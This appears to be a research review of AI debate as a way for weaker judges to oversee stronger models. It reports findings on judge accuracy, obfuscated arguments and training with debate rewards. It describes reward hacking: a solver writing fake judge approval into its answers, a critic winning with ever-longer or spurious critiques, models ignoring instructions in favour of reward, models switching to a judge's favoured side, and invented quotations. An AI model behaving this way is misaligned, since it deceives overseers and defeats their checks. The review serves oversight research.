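Debaters can take turns or write at the same time. When they take turns, the second debater reads the first one's latest argument before answering and gets the last word, while debaters who write at the same time see only the previous rounds. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats. Four models debated 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, before a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of the six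 pairings of models.

In Xu's group debates, by contrast, a model had more influence when it spoke first. An early answer in a group debate can sway everyone who speaks later, while the last speaker in a judged debate benefits because nobody can rebut the final argument. When debaters argue simultaneously, neither gets the last word, but the judge still reads one argument first, so researchers often show the judge each debate in both orders.

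Most experiments also limit the length of each turn, to 200 words in this case. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes another rule, which lets debaters support their claims with certified quotes from a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge can't see. A debater can still quote selectively but can't pass off an invented passage as real.

Researchers usually assign one debater to defend the true answer and the other to defend a false one. Elasky and colleagues tested a version in which the proposer defends its own answer and the critic decides whether to disagree.

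Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They often assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50%. This makes consultancy fairly easy to beat, because its judge hears the case for the truth only half the time, while a debate judge always hears it. Elasky's team used "open" consultancy, in which the adviser argues for its own answer. This is harder to beat when the adviser is usually right.

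### False arguments that nobody can refute

Debate relies on an honest debater being able to point out the flaw in a false argument. In their experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano encountered a case where this fails, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to explain the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which. Nine times out of ten he challenges a true claim and loses. If he guesses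 correctly, Alice divides that part into ten smaller parts and he has to guess again. A judge could run the quick test too, so the practical worry is about arguments with no such shortcut.

In the new protocol, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He gives a probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. In simplified form, her reward is

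reward = direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

where direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In the prime example, Bob gives each of the ten claims 90%. If Alice picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. She can't profit from a flaw that she can't find either. In the full protocol, most rounds check Bob's probabilities against one another, and human judgement enters only in the last round.

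Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can counter a false argument using computation comparable to Alice's. In the proof, however, the computation he needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts Alice divides the argument into at each step. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so she has to use only a few parts at a time.

An honest Alice also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small doubts about its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A proof with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, because an error in any step invalidates the proof. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there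 are. The protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts.

If a true argument has no stable version, the protocol rejects it along with the false ones. Barnes objected to this in a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work. She wrote that the original problem was to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

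The first attempt to train models this way failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, for both roles on reading-comprehension questions. The models either learned to exploit weaknesses in the one playing Bob or fell into uninformative habits. Guan and Hou argue that scale wasn't the only cause, but an experiment with such a small model can't show that. Before training, the model playing Bob sometimes failed to produce a valid probability.

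### From hidden stories to visible questions

In the first encouraging results, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models about a story helped judges who couldn't read it. Elasky's team points out that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, so some of it probably came from debaters finding evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic the same year and found smaller gains over consultancy. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge the question without a debate.

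*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in Khan's experiment reached up to 88% accuracy. Those judges had little reason to hold an opinion about the story beforehand. Rahman's team tested people who already had opinions about the subject.

### Human judges with prior beliefs

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges evaluated 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave an answer and a confidence level, then followed a three-round exchange and answered again. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer.

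In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote simultaneously in each of three turns, using up to 100 words per turn. On one question, one debater argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, while the other argued that the country had only funded research and then given up.

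| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro, debate followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

In Rahman's experiment, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The figures in the abstract are debate's final lead over consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. That lead was 15.2% among mainstream judges and 4.7% among sceptical judges, and the second figure is not statistically significant. The lead was larger among mainstream judges mostly because the single adviser misled them, lowering their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

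When the single adviser had the right answer, it persuaded 75% of the judges who disagreed with it, and when it had the wrong answer, it still persuaded 51%. Judges' confidence was also less reliable after consultancy than after debate, with Brier scores of 0.335 and 0.231 respectively (lower is better, and always reporting 50% scores 0.25).

Debate also improved judges' accuracy in Carro's study. Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 19 changed a wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. But their final accuracy of 57.6% is not statistically distinguishable from guessing between the two answers. They had started below 50%, partly because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic and the researchers had written plausible false statements to match that belief. Those misinformed judges improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate.

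Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. The data don't show that the benefit of debate carried over to the second question, although Carro and colleagues say it did. The final score of 58.4% was not significantly different from chance (p = 1.0 after correcting for multiple tests), and its confidence interval of 49% to 67% includes chance. The rise from 50.6% doesn't establish a carryover either, because the judges' earlier answers were to a different question.

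The researchers also note that these judges scored about the same as those who answered the debated question itself. However, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −15 to +13 percentage points. Debate may well have some effect on related beliefs that the experiment was too small to detect.

### When AI judges benefit

Carro and colleagues found mixed results for AI judges, although their paper's title suggests that debate doesn't help them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the drop, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The other three commercial models showed no significant change. The commercial models gained less from debate than people did, but they started at 85% or higher and so had less room to improve. They still judged these questions more accurately than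 people, with even Claude Sonnet 4 scoring over 20 points higher after debate.

Rahman's results for AI judges are more favorable. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after a debate, about the same as people, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. But GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the experiment did not test whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

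Elasky and colleagues came closer to explaining when an AI judge benefits. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with a weaker model from the same family judging a stronger one's answers. Their measure was macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. For each kind of answer,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting every answer. If 74% of answers are right, such a judge is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 43%. The table shows debate's gain over open consultancy in percentage points and the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the answer for itself.

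| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Checked, with one adviser | Checked, with debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. The critics in these pairs were better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges treated the critics' objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critics were no better at this than the judges, and the judges often just summarized what they had read.

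On the programming problems, a second adviser using the same amount of computation didn't close the gap, so the gain there came from the criticism, not extra text. But a simpler prompt halved the larger Qwen pair's gain to 7.3 points, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated June 2026) adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

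### Debate as a training reward

Better verdicts could make better rewards for training a model, but Elasky's team didn't train one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had earlier reported that training models to win debates made judges more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). A harder test is whether a judge's verdicts stay reliable while a model is being trained on them. Models trained this way often learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

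In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, so six out of eight earned 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge ruled. The critic received the rest of the reward, which was 0.25 in that example.

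Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write comments in the judge's voice, such as saying that the judge was convinced. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers did this. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the real answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and the result with the answer key.

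The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't decline later. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. But debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because half of the training went into the critic.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also discuss another team's similar experiment, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The other team's model could already solve most of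 its problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why that team weakened it by limiting its private reasoning.

In the experiment, training led the critic and the solver to follow their rewards over their instructions. In one version, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for opposing them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers won more often. Wynn's agents, by contrast, were merely promised a reward for accuracy in the prompt, and they kept abandoning correct answers. A designer who wants debaters to respond to a reward should therefore train them on it.

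All this evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may be much worse at telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions of value.

### Assigned sides and debaters' beliefs

Assigning opposite sides usually forces one debater to argue against what it believes. Carro and colleagues (2025) asked models opinion questions, repeating and rewording each one to find the model's settled view, and then had each model argue both sides. All four models won more often when they defended their own view.

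The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the models and the judge may hold similar views because of similar training, so a debater arguing for its own view is usually arguing for the judge's as well. In simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever model defended it.

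A second test fits this explanation. GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told what the models that wrote them believed, and it rated the arguments models made against their own views as clearer and more relevant. The models' wins therefore don't seem to have come from writing better arguments for what they believed.

Assigning sides to debaters favors the truth only if their beliefs are mostly true. If two copies of a model share a mistake, the copy assigned the right answer has to argue against its own belief, perhaps before a judge that makes the same mistake.

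Debaters who can choose their sides may choose the one the judge favors. Carro's team told models about a judge whose values conflicted with the models' own view, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without the description. A designer who lets debaters choose should therefore hide the judge's opinions from them. Hiding those opinions seems to matter less when sides are assigned. In Rahman's experiment, AI judges with assigned personas scored 78.5% when the debaters knew those personas and 77.3% when they didn't.

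### More rounds and panels of judges

Extra rounds of debate add little when the judge is competent. Elasky and colleagues gave judges either the full debate or just the opening statements. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict either way 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no advantage in letting the solver answer the critic.

The rebuttal did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With a rebuttal, this judge trained the solver almost as well as the normal judge did without one. But the critic sometimes invented quotations, and the solver sometimes responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

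Several judges can also combine their verdicts. Carro and colleagues (2026) put 216 people who had already judged debates into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. These answers went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These groups existed only in the analysis, so the result shows the effect of counting votes, not how a real panel behaves. The gain is also about the size that arithmetic predicts. Voting makes a group more accurate if its judges are well informed, but less accurate if they are misled. A majority of three independent judges is right about 65% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only about 43% if each is right 45% of the time.

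Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. Of the 127 people who took part in small-group discussions, 63.0% were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking for three to ten minutes. Another 105 people discussed the question with two AI models that argued opposite sides, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Discussion among AI judges sometimes made them less accurate. Carro's team formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some copies to start from a false belief. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came mainly from panels where most members had started from the true belief, which suggests that being in the majority didn't protect correct judges from persuasion.

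Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of the same model got slightly worse. This resembles the results for mixed groups of AI forecasters. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from using different models. The researchers also didn't test a vote among mixed judges without discussion, which might have worked as well.

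### Designs that these experiments leave untested

Both human studies asked judges for an answer before the debate. Researchers need this first answer to measure improvement, but giving it could affect the final verdict. In Bago's experiment with news headlines, a rushed first judgement still influenced people after they had time to think. But writing down a view before hearing the debaters might help judges notice when they are giving in to pressure. Researchers could test how the first answer affects verdicts by having a randomly chosen half of the judges skip it.

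Proper scoring rules have not yet been used to reward judges. Rahman's team used the Brier score to measure judges' confidence, and Guan and Hou used it to train the debater who assigns probabilities. Paying judges by their Brier score would test whether the incentive makes them check arguments more carefully. Judges' confidence is already somewhat informative. Across Carro's human judges, 61% of the verdicts after a debate were correct, rising to 74% among those given with at least 75% confidence. An AI judge would probably need to be trained on the score instead.

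These experiments also didn't vary how long a human judge had to think. Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes on average, and Carro's judges read at most 600 words of debate. A judge with a day to check the sources might do much better, or might use little of that time, as people did when judging headlines. Beth Barnes has argued for experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply and can reach the right answer very reliably, instead of large studies that look for a small advantage over consultancy.
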